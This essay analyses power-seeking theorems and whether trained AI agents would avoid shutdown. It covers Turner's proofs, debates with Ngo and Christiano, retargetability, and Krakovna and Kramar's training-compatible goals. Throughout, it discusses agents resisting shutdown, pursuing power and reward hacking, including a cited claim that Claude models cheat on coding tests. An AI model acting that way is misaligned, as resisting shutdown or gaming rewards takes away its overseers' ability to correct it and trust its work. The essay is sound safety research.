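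The theorems show that optimal agents tend to seek POWER, which measures how well placed an agent is to achieve goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales also does better from a state with high POWER. The other argument, that optimal agents therefore tend to seek power over us, relies on the everyday meaning of "power". Whether an agent would gain by disempowering people depends on what it wants, and the theorems don't settle that.

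Thorstad's 2024 paper adds that many power-seeking theorems consider agents without much moral understanding, although existing systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements. This is a weak objection to the theorems as statements about optimal policies, but a better reason to doubt that a trained system would follow an optimal policy that ignores the welfare of bystanders. If a reward function gives no weight to their welfare, its optimal policy ignores it, and so will any agent that follows the policy, however well the agent understands ethics.

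A Markov decision process has only one agent, which makes it hard to judge how far POWER-seeking is from catastrophe. Any other people in the model are part of the rules that determine the next state, so they have no POWER that the agent could take away. Turner and colleagues left to future work the question of when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents.

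## Why the theorems' lead author came to doubt the optimal-policy reading

The objections about designers, logs and Dreamland apply even to an agent that follows an optimal policy. Alex Turner, the theorems' lead author, came to question the more basic assumption that optimal policies tell us much about the systems that training produces. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, had raised this objection with him in a long exchange of online comments. Turner, who had not yet extended his theorems to agents that fall short of the optimum, rejected it at the time but later added a note saying that Ngo had been right.

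### The exchange with Ngo

Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals, such as staying in operation. Ngo answered that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner that has no goals yet will probably develop such goals if it is trained on a random reward function, but a randomly initialised network trained on the same function will probably get stuck in a local optimum before it can represent a goal. Ngo thought people had the planner in mind too often. Developers also choose the rewards throughout the training that precedes long-term planning, so they might produce a capable system that never develops large-scale ambitions.

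Turner agreed that the path matters and said he had mostly been discussing optimal policies. Ngo then objected to thinking about optimal policies at all. He asked which arrangement of neurons would be best for human reproductive success. People with that arrangement would probably be born knowing enormous amounts, so thinking about them doesn't help predict what actual people do.

Turner defended studying the simpler case first, partly by pointing out that practitioners often use algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. In a footnote, he conceded that the proofs he knew of covered tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for each state and which nobody uses for serious applications.

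Ngo took that footnote as a concession of the point about convergence, because almost none of the non-trivial results carry over to networks. He added that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and require infinite computation. We can also say useful things about a system without knowing the optimum. Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was not going to take over the world.

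Turner compared his method to the physicist's spherical cow, where one starts with a simplified cow and then considers which differences from real cows matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications change what is being modelled. In his version of the joke, making the cow spherical also makes it infinitely heavy, so a model that seems to predict the cow will roll downhill actually predicts that it will swallow the hill. He said that an optimal policy in tabular form is a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases.

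Turner's best answer was that we can rule out bad moves without finding the best one. He didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him deliver checkmate in two moves. He accepted that this reasoning has limits. If some convoluted series of actions happened to turn an agent into a god, optimal agents with almost any goal would perform it at once, but it would be silly to expect the same of a real agent. He thought shutdown was different because a better alternative is easy to find. For a randomly drawn reward function, even a human can usually think of a policy that earns more than shutting down, so a superintelligent agent could too.

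That largely answers the complaint about infinite computation. An agent doesn't have to be optimal to notice that it would get more reward by staying on. But it does have to be trying to get more of what that reward function rewards, and Ngo questioned in his last comments whether a trained agent would be.

Ngo wrote that instrumental convergence concerns behaviour after training, when a system pursues whatever goals it has learned, and that the goals it might learn are very different from the space of reward functions. Networks might readily learn to follow rules but hardly ever learn to plan towards outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function would then do well without developing a drive to survive or acquire resources. Ngo expected Turner to say that rule-followers would never reach the optimum, and replied in advance that he was objecting to this very appeal to optimality.

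Turner called this a good point but separate from the complaint about complexity. He concluded that the theorems help us understand what a superintelligent system won't do, as long as its goal matches its reward function. He also concluded that people should consider which policies gradient descent tends to produce. He remained highly sceptical that the idealised theory could make anyone reason worse.

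Turner withdrew this defence in a later note. He wrote that he had thought about the exchange several times, and that not listening to Ngo was "a serious error and made my work way less impactful".

### What reward does during training

Turner set out his new view in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He credits conversations with Quintin Pope, who had challenged his implicit assumptions about alignment.

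The essay defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer rewarded for eating pizza would rather skip the pizza and get the reward than eat the pizza and get none. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so a reward optimizer need not represent reward internally.

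Turner disagrees with the many people who expected very capable trained policies to be reward optimizers. He argues that reward's role in training is to change the parameters so that rewarded actions become more likely. He has compared reward to a learning rate set separately for each piece of data, although the comparison is loose because a negative reward also reverses the direction of the change. Once training stops, the policy acts on whatever computations the updates produced, and training doesn't guarantee that those computations represent reward or aim at it.

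In a comment on the essay, Turner used a maze to explain what he expected instead. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the exit. The updates strengthen computations that output "right" when the exit is to the right and not when a wall is. He therefore expects the network to develop features that track walls and exits. A computer also stores the reward as a number, which may correlate perfectly with success, but the agent did not use that number when it chose where to go.

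This doesn't rule out a policy that thinks about reward. If a network already acts to get reward, and succeeds, the updates will reinforce that thinking too. Another writer restated Turner's claim in a narrower, easier-to-defend form: running a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function.

Turner has since said that prominent people in 2022 were predicting disaster on the assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers more or less by definition. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" as an example. One commenter thought fewer people were making this mistake than Turner believed. Turner replied that he had spent fifteen minutes looking for reinforcement learning researchers who had made his objection to *Reward is Enough*, a well-known paper in the field, and had found none.

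### From the best policy for R to an agent trained on R

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions. To forecast an agent's behavior from them, a reader has to reason roughly as follows. Developers will train an agent on some reward function R. For most choices of R, optimal policies avoid shutdown. An agent trained on R will behave much like an optimal policy for R. So the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

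Turner and colleagues proved only the claim about optimal policies. The forecast also depends on extending that claim from policies that are optimal for R to policies trained on R, and Turner's essay removes the usual reason for doing so.

Suppose developers train a cleaning robot with a reward of 1 for every step at which the room is clean, and nobody tries to switch the robot off during training. One network plans ahead to collect as many clean-room steps as it can. Another has learned habits, such as sweeping wherever it sees dirt. If the habits are good enough, both networks earn the highest possible return. When a technician later reaches for the off switch, the optimal policy for this reward prevents the shutdown if it can, because a robot that is off earns nothing more. The planner may do the same, but the robot with habits goes on sweeping.

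The forecast fails for one of the two robots, even though the theorem is correct about R and training may have reached the lowest attainable loss. Attempted shutdowns during training would bring that robot's behavior closer to the forecast, because the updates would strengthen whatever actions happened to delay the technician.

The count over permutations doesn't carry over to trained agents either. In the waiting game, two thirds of the reward functions in an orbit favour waiting. We would need to know which policies training produces from each reward function before concluding that two thirds of trained agents would wait, even in situations that training never covered.

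### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the use of human feedback in reinforcement learning, commented that imperfect optimisation need not change the conclusion. He agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies. But he argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by picking the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so he expected gradient descent to favour reward-seeking policies over time. He considered a model's lower loss a strong reason to expect training to produce it rather than a model with higher loss, and thought anyone who expects otherwise should explain specifically how gradient descent will fall short.

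He also suggested that a general appeal to local search would prove too much, because by the same logic Turner ought to be surprised that GPT-3, an early large language model, ever uses the meanings of words instead of relying on statistical associations between them.

Christiano's view that reward-seekers earn more depends on imperfect grading. Suppose a correct answer normally earns 1, but in 2% of training episodes the grader gives the 1 to something else instead. A policy that aims at reward can average 1 per episode, while one that always aims at the task averages 0.98. If the network can compute both policies, then training selects against the one that only aims at the task, on the loss-minima reading. On the local-gradient reading, the updates favour the wrongly rewarded actions only if the current network sometimes takes them. Even then, the updates may strengthen a narrow trick instead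 of a general interest in reward.

Turner replied that a lower loss explains why a model *should* appear, but not how training would produce it. He thought the comparison with GPT-3 was weak because supervised training supplies exact gradients towards the desired output, whereas a reinforcement learner doesn't update on experiences it hasn't had. In methods such as DQN, which learn to estimate the value of each action, the loss also keeps changing because it depends on stored experience generated by the agent's own behaviour.

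He also pointed out that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but did not produce minds that try to maximise it, so "we select for agents on X" can't be enough to establish that the agents will optimise X. Christiano saw no connection between this and any particular failure of gradient descent, and remarked that people do seem to have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren. The example of evolution refutes the claim that selection on X must produce optimisers of X, but not Christiano's weaker claim that a lower loss makes a model more likely.

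### The blueberry

Turner illustrated one way training could fall short with an agent that past updates have reinforced for reaching raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. The agent now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it understands its own training, it can foresee that getting the blueberry would lead to updates that make it seek blueberries instead of raspberries. Because it wants raspberries, it stays out of the maze, and training never includes an episode that could change this preference.

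Suppose the agent enters the maze with probability p and always finds the blueberry when it does. The expected return is (1 − p) + 100p. If p is a logistic function of a single parameter, the slope is 99p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p does. If p starts at one in a million, gradient ascent with exact gradients and a step size of 1 would need about 10,000 updates to raise it to one half. With a method that learns from sampled episodes, the agent would take a million episodes, on average, to find its first blueberry.

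The example fails if the training method makes the agent enter the maze in, say, 1% of episodes regardless of its preferences, because the agent would then encounter a blueberry about once every hundred episodes. Turner granted that an agent forced to pursue reward directly would come to pursue it, and said his claim was mostly about exploration and about agents that manipulate their own training.

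Another commenter found the raspberry-lover implausible because an agent that can predict how a future update will change it can also predict the reward, and any sensible planner would go for the 100. The commenter bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, would take the blueberry, but gave no experimental result. Another participant replied on Turner's behalf that such an agent may predict reward accurately and still choose using a learned value estimate that doesn't match it. The commenter answered that EfficientZero's updates would correct the estimate, and that we can't infer how often a mismatch occurs from the fact that it's possible.

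On 18 September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a learned model. This restriction excludes EfficientZero. A later critic dismissed the essay as covering only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and argued that Anthropic's Claude models reward-hack because language models do optimise reward.

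The charge of obsolescence is too strong, since developers have widely used PPO and related methods to train language models. The reward hacking matters more, because a model that cheats on a coding test is choosing reward over completing the task, as a reward optimizer would. But to count as one, the model would have to make that choice reliably, including in situations where training never rewarded cheating, and individual hacks don't establish that.

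### Whether reward is an easy goal to learn

Even a system that pursues goals may not take reward as one of them. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo argued that reward is a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and has little connection to what a policy directly observes. He thought policies might converge on it with enough training, but guessed that superhuman systems would arrive first, and would have either killed everyone or solved alignment before that convergence happened.

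Christiano replied that AI systems observe only their training data, and that reward is another kind of data with a similarly central role. Some methods also train a network to predict reward directly. He found Ngo's argument more plausible against the claim that AI would certainly seize power to get reward than against the claim that there was a 50% chance it would.

Turner argued that people learn partly by reinforcement, yet care about many things in the world besides the signals that drive this learning. Christiano considered this very weak evidence, because evolution had other ways to make people care about the world. Suppose there was an 80% chance that people would care about the world even if reinforcement learners usually care about reward. The observation could then favour the opposite hypothesis by a factor of at most 1/0.8 = 1.25. He thought the real effect on his odds was under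 10%.

Turner answered that evolution could just as well have produced parents who care only about the pleasant feelings that children bring, since looking after children may be the best way to get those feelings. Vivek Hebbar then asked whether such a parent would die for a child. Turner said probably not, and counted this as weak evidence against his position.

Ajeya Cotra, whose work Ngo had criticised, put the chance that a system would care about some version of reward at roughly 50%. She added that her argument about AI takeover also applied to systems that earn high reward for other reasons. She considered a strategic system that maximises reward to be the best case, so she thought it was useful to show that even this case ends badly. Ngo strongly disagreed that it was the best case, because policies could learn human values instead.

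### Corrections to the paper and the post

Turner put a warning at the top of the blog post that uses the waiting game to explain the power-seeking theorems. He writes that the post treats reward functions as specifying goals, and that this misconception can seriously damage a reader's ability to understand how AI works. He also added disclaimers to the 2021 paper and considers the updated version passable.

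In his view, the 2021 paper makes the mistake very strongly. Its 2022 sequel, which he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, makes it less strongly, he thinks, because the sequel discusses utility functions and learned policies and because he revised it after changing his mind. He was still reluctant to publicise the sequel, because he thought the usual worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided and that sharing another such result would make matters worse.

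The podcast AXRP (2021) lists Turner's co-authors on the first paper as Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Tadepalli. Turner wrote his corrections in the first person, and they are not evidence that his co-authors share his doubts. Tadepalli did co-write the sequel, whose abstract states that trained agents need not be even approximately reward-optimal. One can accept that claim without agreeing with Turner that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment.

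### What Turner still endorses

Turner has not withdrawn the proofs. He says he is still proud of the first paper and thinks it was well written within its scope. In the same note where he conceded the argument to Ngo, he maintained that the theorems show something interesting about agents that plan with an internal utility function.

Suppose a trained network predicts the outcomes of several plans, scores each outcome with some internal function U, such as a count of diamonds or paperclips, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The theorems can then apply with U in place of the reward function and the outcomes the network distinguishes in place of the environment's states. If the other conditions hold, most permutations of U will favour plans that keep the agent running. This argument doesn't use the reward function from training, so the objection in *Reward is not the optimization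 target* doesn't affect it.

This version also turns the dispute about the log of button presses into a question about how the network represents states, which researchers could in principle investigate. If the network's internal model leaves out the log, candy followed by the left button and candy followed by the right button count as one outcome, and the two-thirds majority for waiting returns. If the model includes the log and U can depend on it in any way, the majority disappears again.

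Thorstad's objection that designers don't choose R at random still applies in a new form, because training doesn't choose U at random either. The argument also doesn't apply to Ngo's rule-followers, who have no such function to maximise.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, likewise starts from an agent that already has a goal. He argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a settled goal generally stands to gain from making human intervention less likely, and cites the power-seeking theorems as related support. Whether today's most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable is, for him, an open empirical question.

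## Power-seeking theorems for agents that need not be optimal

The 2021 proofs apply to an agent with an internal utility function only if it always carries out its best plan. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that condition. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) keeps the condition but applies it to a goal the agent has learned, which may differ from the reward that trained it. Both papers come closer to describing trained systems, but they have to make assumptions about training to do so.

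### What makes a choice retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a list of numbers r, such as the rewards of several outcomes, and ends at one of those outcomes. The procedure can be a planner deciding what to do, or a whole training run that produces an agent. P(A | r) is the probability that it ends at an outcome in the set A.

The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation φ of the list redirects it whenever it favours A:

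if P(A | r) > P(B | r), then P(B | φr) > P(A | φr)

For such a procedure, every orbit contains at least as many lists that favour B as lists that favour A. The proof is the pairing argument from the 2021 theorems. Applying φ turns each list that favours A into one that favours B, and no two lists become the same list because a permutation can be undone.

A stronger version uses n permutations. Suppose each one turns every list that favours A into a list that favours B, and no two produce the same list, even from different starting lists. Then at least n times as many lists favour B as favour A. If only some lists are allowed, the permuted lists must be among them.

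The endings of the waiting game give a small example, with candy as the only member of A, and chocolate and the hug as the members of B. One ending is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. A *Boltzmann* chooser picks each ending with probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice noisier. At T = 1 the probabilities are:

| Ending worth 1 | Candy | Chocolate or hug |
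|---|---|---|
| Candy | 0.576 | 0.424 |
| Chocolate | 0.212 | 0.788 |
| Hug | 0.212 | 0.788 |

Swapping the payoffs of candy and chocolate turns the first row into the second, and swapping those of candy and the hug turns it into the third. The chooser therefore favours the larger set under two payoff lists for each one under which it favours candy. An optimal agent shows the same ratio, although this chooser misses the valuable ending more than 40% of the time.

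The swaps work for any payoffs. Suppose candy's weight, e^(payoff/T), exceeds the other two weights combined. Swapping candy's payoff with chocolate's gives the larger set that big weight plus the hug's, and leaves candy with only chocolate's old weight. If T is above 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, the chooser favours the larger set even when candy has a payoff of 1 and the others have 0. There is then no preference for candy to redirect, so the definition holds trivially.

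The probability of candy, averaged over the three rows, is exactly 1/3 at every temperature. Any rule that treats the endings alike except for their payoffs gives the same average, even one that picks at random. The two-thirds majority therefore results from this equal treatment and from B having two members while A has one, not from good decision-making.

An appendix to the longer version of the paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proves the result for a range of rules. It covers agents that minimise their payoff, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and satisficers, which pick at random among the options above some threshold. A table compares four of the rules on payoffs of 10, 5 and 0. According to the caption, two thirds of the permutations strictly favour the larger set under each rule. This is wrong for the satisficer,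 because in the table two of the six permutations favour the larger set and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds, since it compares only the permutations with a strict preference and none of them favours the smaller set. But "most" in these results can mean most of the permutations with a strict preference, even when those are a minority of all permutations.

The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always takes the candy, whatever the payoffs, because that procedure is not retargetable. The theorem is also hard to apply to a network that learns only by imitating demonstrations, since its training has no reward function to permute.

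### Choosing an outcome and getting there

Under every rule in the appendix, the agent chooses an outcome and then reaches it. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish driving to a random destination from turning the steering wheel at random.

Suppose an agent in the waiting game had to wait five times in a row to reach the chocolate or the hug, and could take the candy each time instead. An agent that picks one of the three endings at random, and knows how to reach it, would pass up the candy two times in three. An agent that picks each action at random would pass it up once in 32 attempts.

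Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to examine agents that have to learn their route. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Points are so rare that the game was long a standard test of exploration, and algorithms had only recently solved it when Turner and Tadepalli wrote.

At the start the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. An agent that assigns a reward to each first action and picks the highest tends not to go down, because four of the five actions are something else. But suppose every action except "down" kills the player. An agent that assigns rewards to the screens it could see much later will then tend to go down, because it has to survive to see most of them. Both agents are retargetable but tend to make opposite choices, so anyone who calls a system retargetable has to specify what its rewards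 apply to. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful.

They then ask whether agents leave the first room when the reward depends on the screen after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, because the player can be in more places with more combinations of items. An agent that could search every sequence of 1,000 actions for the best final screen would therefore leave under the great majority of reward functions.

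No one trains agents by exhaustive search, so Turner and Tadepalli turn to reinforcement learning with a reward for each item the player holds at the end. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to get out of the first room. It trains an agent that stays there however the rewards are permuted, because a reward that the agent never encounters can't affect its training.

Now suppose an algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword there, while the first room contains only a key. If the trained agent stays for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would make the agent leave for the sword. The algorithm is therefore simply retargetable away from the first room. (An agent that could bring back both items would leave under any positive values, which also satisfies the definition.) The argument excludes reward functions that value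 everything equally, because an agent trained on one would stay in the first room by default. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games like this, probably reaches far more combinations of items, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable.

In the waiting game, exploration can completely override the count. Suppose an untrained agent waits with probability one in a million, and training samples 10,000 episodes. The probability that any of these episodes includes a wait is about 1%. The trained agent will therefore almost certainly take the candy whichever ending is worth 1, even though waiting is optimal for two of the three reward functions.

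### The assumption about training

The theorem is a counting argument, and it is correct. Applying it to trained systems requires showing that if training on some reward function yields an agent that doesn't seek power, then training on a permuted version yields one that does. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. They establish retargetability for a simple learner that tries out first actions, argue for it less formally in the exploration examples, and offer what they call speculation about large neural networks.

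The speculation is that highly capable trained agents may pursue goals represented inside the network, and that different reward functions would instil different goals, much as changing someone's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Better algorithms are also expected to be more retargetable, because developers want methods that can train an agent for many tasks.

This second expectation is plausible but covers only half of what the theorem needs. A method that can train a robot to clean, cook or garden is retargetable across those tasks. The robot may still respond to an off switch the same way whichever task it was trained on, for instance because it started from the same pretrained network each time. To predict that most reward functions would make it resist being switched off, we would need to know that permuting rewards changes its response to the switch as well as its choice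 of task.

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a procedure converges to one that tends to seek power, then under mild conditions it will also tend to seek power after some finite number of steps. Their example is value iteration, which computes the value of each state in a table and eventually finds an optimal policy from any starting values. If the conjecture is right, the effect of a random starting point eventually disappears. But the number of steps required can be far too large for any real run, as it was in the waiting game when the agent began with almost no chance of choosing chocolate.

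The theorem counts permutations, so the objection that designers don't pick rewards at random still applies. Thorstad focuses on the 2021 model because most later power-seeking theorems, including this one, build on it, and he expects many of his criticisms to apply to them too.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar, both at DeepMind, accept two of the main complaints about the earlier results: an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward, and training shapes its goals, so they are not random draws from all possible reward functions. They ask whether power-seeking is still likely once we take training into account.

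The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is best in each state that it visited in training. These reward functions can assign any values to unvisited states, as long as the agent's behaviour in training remains optimal.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin is always at the end of the level. The set includes the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end, since either would produce the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, a trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

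Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of the goals in this set, with every goal equally likely, and that it behaves optimally in training. In effect, this replaces the optimal-policy reading with a loss-minima reading in which goals take the place of parameter settings. The prediction for a new situation then depends on what would be best there under most of the goals that fit the training data, rather than under the training reward.

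Assuming that the network learned a goal lets us predict more about the waiting game's second starting state, which training never used. The loss minima alone gave no majority for waiting there. A goal that fits the training behaviour has to rank chocolate at least as high as candy and the hug. The second state leads to the same three endings, so an agent that pursues any such goal will wait there too, ties aside. If the second state instead led to three endings that never occurred in training, training would not constrain their rewards, and waiting would be best for two thirds of the ways to assign them. Both predictions assume only that the network has a goal that fits its training behaviour.

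### The shutdown result

Krakovna and Kramar place the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down, leading to a final state whose reward it collects once. The other actions keep it running, and some lead to states it can keep returning to.

Let S be the reward for shutdown and L the reward of one such recurrent state. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to that state if the agent goes there and keeps returning. Apart from a shared factor of γ, shutdown is worth S and the recurrent state is worth at least VL. The proof assumes that no reward is negative and that V is greater than 1.

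If shutting down is optimal, then S ≥ VL, so S is larger than L. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth L and the recurrent state worth at least VS, so the agent stays on. The swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is still compatible with training.

If n recurrent states qualify, each provides a different swap, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies. For each goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown, at least n lead it to avoid shutdown, so the proportion that lead it to avoid shutdown is at least n/(n + 1). This lower bound is one half with one recurrent state, three quarters with three and 99% with 99.

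The number of qualifying states depends on the agent's discount rate γ. If the agent reaches a state after k steps and can stay there forever, then V = γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). A state ten steps away qualifies when γ is above roughly 0.825, and one a hundred steps away qualifies when γ is above roughly 0.966.

For patient agents, n/(n + 1) can greatly understate the proportion, because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. For example, suppose there is one recurrent state next to the new state, the discount rate is 0.99, and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. V is then 100, so shutdown is optimal only if its reward is more than 100 times the recurrent state's reward. That happens for 0.5% of goals, although the general bound allows up to 50%.

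Much of this depends on ruling out negative rewards. If rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, the same agent avoids shutdown for exactly half of all goals, because for the other half staying on brings negative reward forever and shutdown is better. With three recurrent states to choose from, the proportion rises to about seven eighths, so the tendency to avoid shutdown survives if the agent has enough options.

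Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training. Their proof also requires that the agent can't reach the new situation from those training states, but they don't list this assumption. Suppose that an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step in its training area, while a shutdown state it could reach from there gives 10 once and all other new states give 0. With a discount rate of 0.99, staying in the training area is worth about 100, so this goal is compatible with the agent having stayed there. If the 10 is swapped onto a recurrent new state, an agent with the resulting goal would have left the training area to collect 10 at every step, so that goal is not compatible with having stayed. The problem doesn't arise in CoinRun, because an agent can't walk from one level into a different version of it.

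### What the learned goal leaves out

Clark comments that the result replaces optimality with compatibility with training as the idealisation. That is true of the training reward, which the agent no longer has to pursue. But Krakovna and Kramar still assume that the agent pursues its learned goal optimally, even in a situation it has never encountered. Their proof compares the best policies before and after the swap. An agent whose goal favours staying on can still accept shutdown because it didn't think of the alternative.

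The assumption also excludes agents without goals, such as the cleaning robot that had learned only habits. Its behaviour fits many reward functions, but it hasn't learned any of them. The first simplification Krakovna and Kramar list is that the agent learns a goal, and they would like to see work on how likely this is to hold.

The other important assumption is that every compatible goal is equally likely. A network doesn't value each new state independently, because it uses the same parameters for many inputs. If developers have shut an agent down in many training episodes and rewarded it for cooperating, what it learned will probably affect how it treats a slightly different off switch. The theorem allows the agent to assign any value to the new shutdown state, provided that state counts as unvisited. If a state describes the whole world, almost every situation after training is new,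 and the assumption that rewards can be permuted freely becomes correspondingly unrealistic.

Thorstad argues that misgeneralisation should narrow as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He considers such a mistake much less likely in a system trained on text about nearly everything, since any current language model can explain what is wrong with it. A model could explain the mistake and still have the goal, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But broader training does reduce the set of compatible goals, which leaves less room for the permutations on which the theorem relies.

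A follow-up, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is. This approach does not require estimating how common such agents are among all those that training might have produced.

### Whether the danger lies in the plans

Turner later argued more generally, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, that any theorem or argument showing that AI systems will converge on seeking power must assume something about how they turn goals into plans. The essay mentions Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so it dates from November 2025 at the earliest. By "psychology" he means anything that affects how a system works out its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. His evidence is his own theorems with Tadepalli, which hold for some ways of turning goals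 into plans but not for others.

Turner was answering Zack Davis, who had written that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about AI psychology. Turner also quotes a 2023 argument by Rob Bensinger about a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger thinks carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone. In his view, the danger comes from the task and would exist even if the plan came from something with no motives.

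Turner replies that this differs from the usual claim of instrumental convergence, which is that most *goals* favour similar actions. Bensinger's claim is that most successful *plans* for a hard task are dangerous. Turner calls this success-conditioned convergence, and thinks it also depends on the system's psychology. A system that always picks the plan most likely to succeed may well pick a dangerous one, while a system that first discards the dangerous plans will pick a safe one and succeed less often. The world determines how much success the second system gives up, which Turner calls the alignment tax, but whether a system accepts that loss depends on how it chooses. He grants that the danger is in the task itself if there is no safe way to do it, as with torturing everyone forever.

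Suppose that 990 of 1,000 successful plans are dangerous. A plan drawn uniformly at random is dangerous 99% of the time. If training has made the system a thousand times as likely to settle on any given safe plan as on any given dangerous one, the system picks a dangerous plan only about 9% of the time. Bensinger's weighting of plans by length is an assumption about how systems choose, and Turner argues that it needs a defence like any other.

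In the discussion below the essay, one commenter defended the plan-space view with an analogy. If two containers of gas are connected by an open door, closing the door won't trap nearly all the particles on one side, and the obvious explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles look like that. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door very quickly could in principle trap them, but this hardly weakens the explanation. The commenter had no firm view on whether AI plans are similar. Their only complaint was that Turner had shown just that a system could in principle favour safe plans.

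Turner answered that it would still be wrong to blame the space of programs instead of the way we generate them. He is right on that narrow point, but the commenter's question is more useful for forecasting. The gas analogy works because the way people close doors has nothing to do with where the particles are. Developers, by contrast, try to make training respond to whether plans are dangerous by penalising the dangerous ones they catch. How much this helps depends on how many dangerous plans they can recognise and whether the penalties also affect plans no one has examined.

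Turner allows that a weaker conjecture may be true, namely that optimising hard for success will by default produce systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because such plans are so numerous. This conjecture is about what training produces, so evidence about training could support or refute it.

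## The loss-minima reading

Whether hard optimisation yields dangerous plans depends on what training produces. Large neural networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly, so we can study what training produces by asking what all parameter settings with very low loss have in common, without tracing the steps of training. A finished network with very low loss has those shared properties regardless of the optimiser, the order of the data or chance differences between runs.

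Carlsmith uses an analogy to support starting here. Someone searches very hard for the cheapest house on the market. They also have other, poorly understood preferences, which may only break ties. To predict which house they bought, Carlsmith would look at prices first. In training, price corresponds to loss (or reward), and the other preferences correspond to *inductive biases*, meaning whatever besides the data makes a learning method favour one solution over another.

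Comparing losses is a good way to predict which solution training will find if one solution has a much lower loss than the rest. It helps far less with large networks, which have many solutions at about the same loss. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on how data shapes networks, calls this problem underspecification.

### All minima, most minima and most of the volume

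Suppose a system can face ten situations, each with two possible actions, and training fixes its action in three of them. Seven choices remain open, so 2^7 = 128 policies fit the training data equally well.

"Training selects for X" can mean that all 128 policies have X. This is the safest claim, but it covers only what follows from the three trained choices. It covers more if the network can't compute some of the 128 policies, as when the two starting states of the waiting game shared a parameter, but someone then has to show that the network has this limit.

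The claim can also mean that most of the 128 policies that fit the data have X. In any one untrained situation, 64 policies choose one action and 64 choose the other, so neither action has a majority. But only one policy in 128 does what the developer wanted in all seven situations. A forecaster can therefore say that over 99% of these policies will misbehave somewhere, and can push the figure closer to 100% by thinking of more situations, even though the network hasn't changed.

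Or it can mean that the minima with X take up most of the low-loss parameter volume. Many parameter settings can compute the same policy, and some policies have far more settings than others. If half of the low-loss settings compute "always go left", that one policy has as much weight as the other 127 together.

These versions can give different answers, and so can different ways of counting "most". Suppose that a trained agent meets a new copy of the waiting game, with three endings it has never seen. If we count first moves, waiting gets one half, because there are two possible first moves. If we count reward functions, much as Krakovna and Kramar count training-compatible goals, waiting gets two thirds, as before. Both counts are correct. Counting reward functions makes sense if the agent has a goal that ranks the endings, and counting moves makes sense if it has only a habit of pressing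 one button or the other. Neither count measures how much of the parameter space leads to waiting.

The essay *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how the chord is drawn, and for a trained network the corresponding procedure is the training run.

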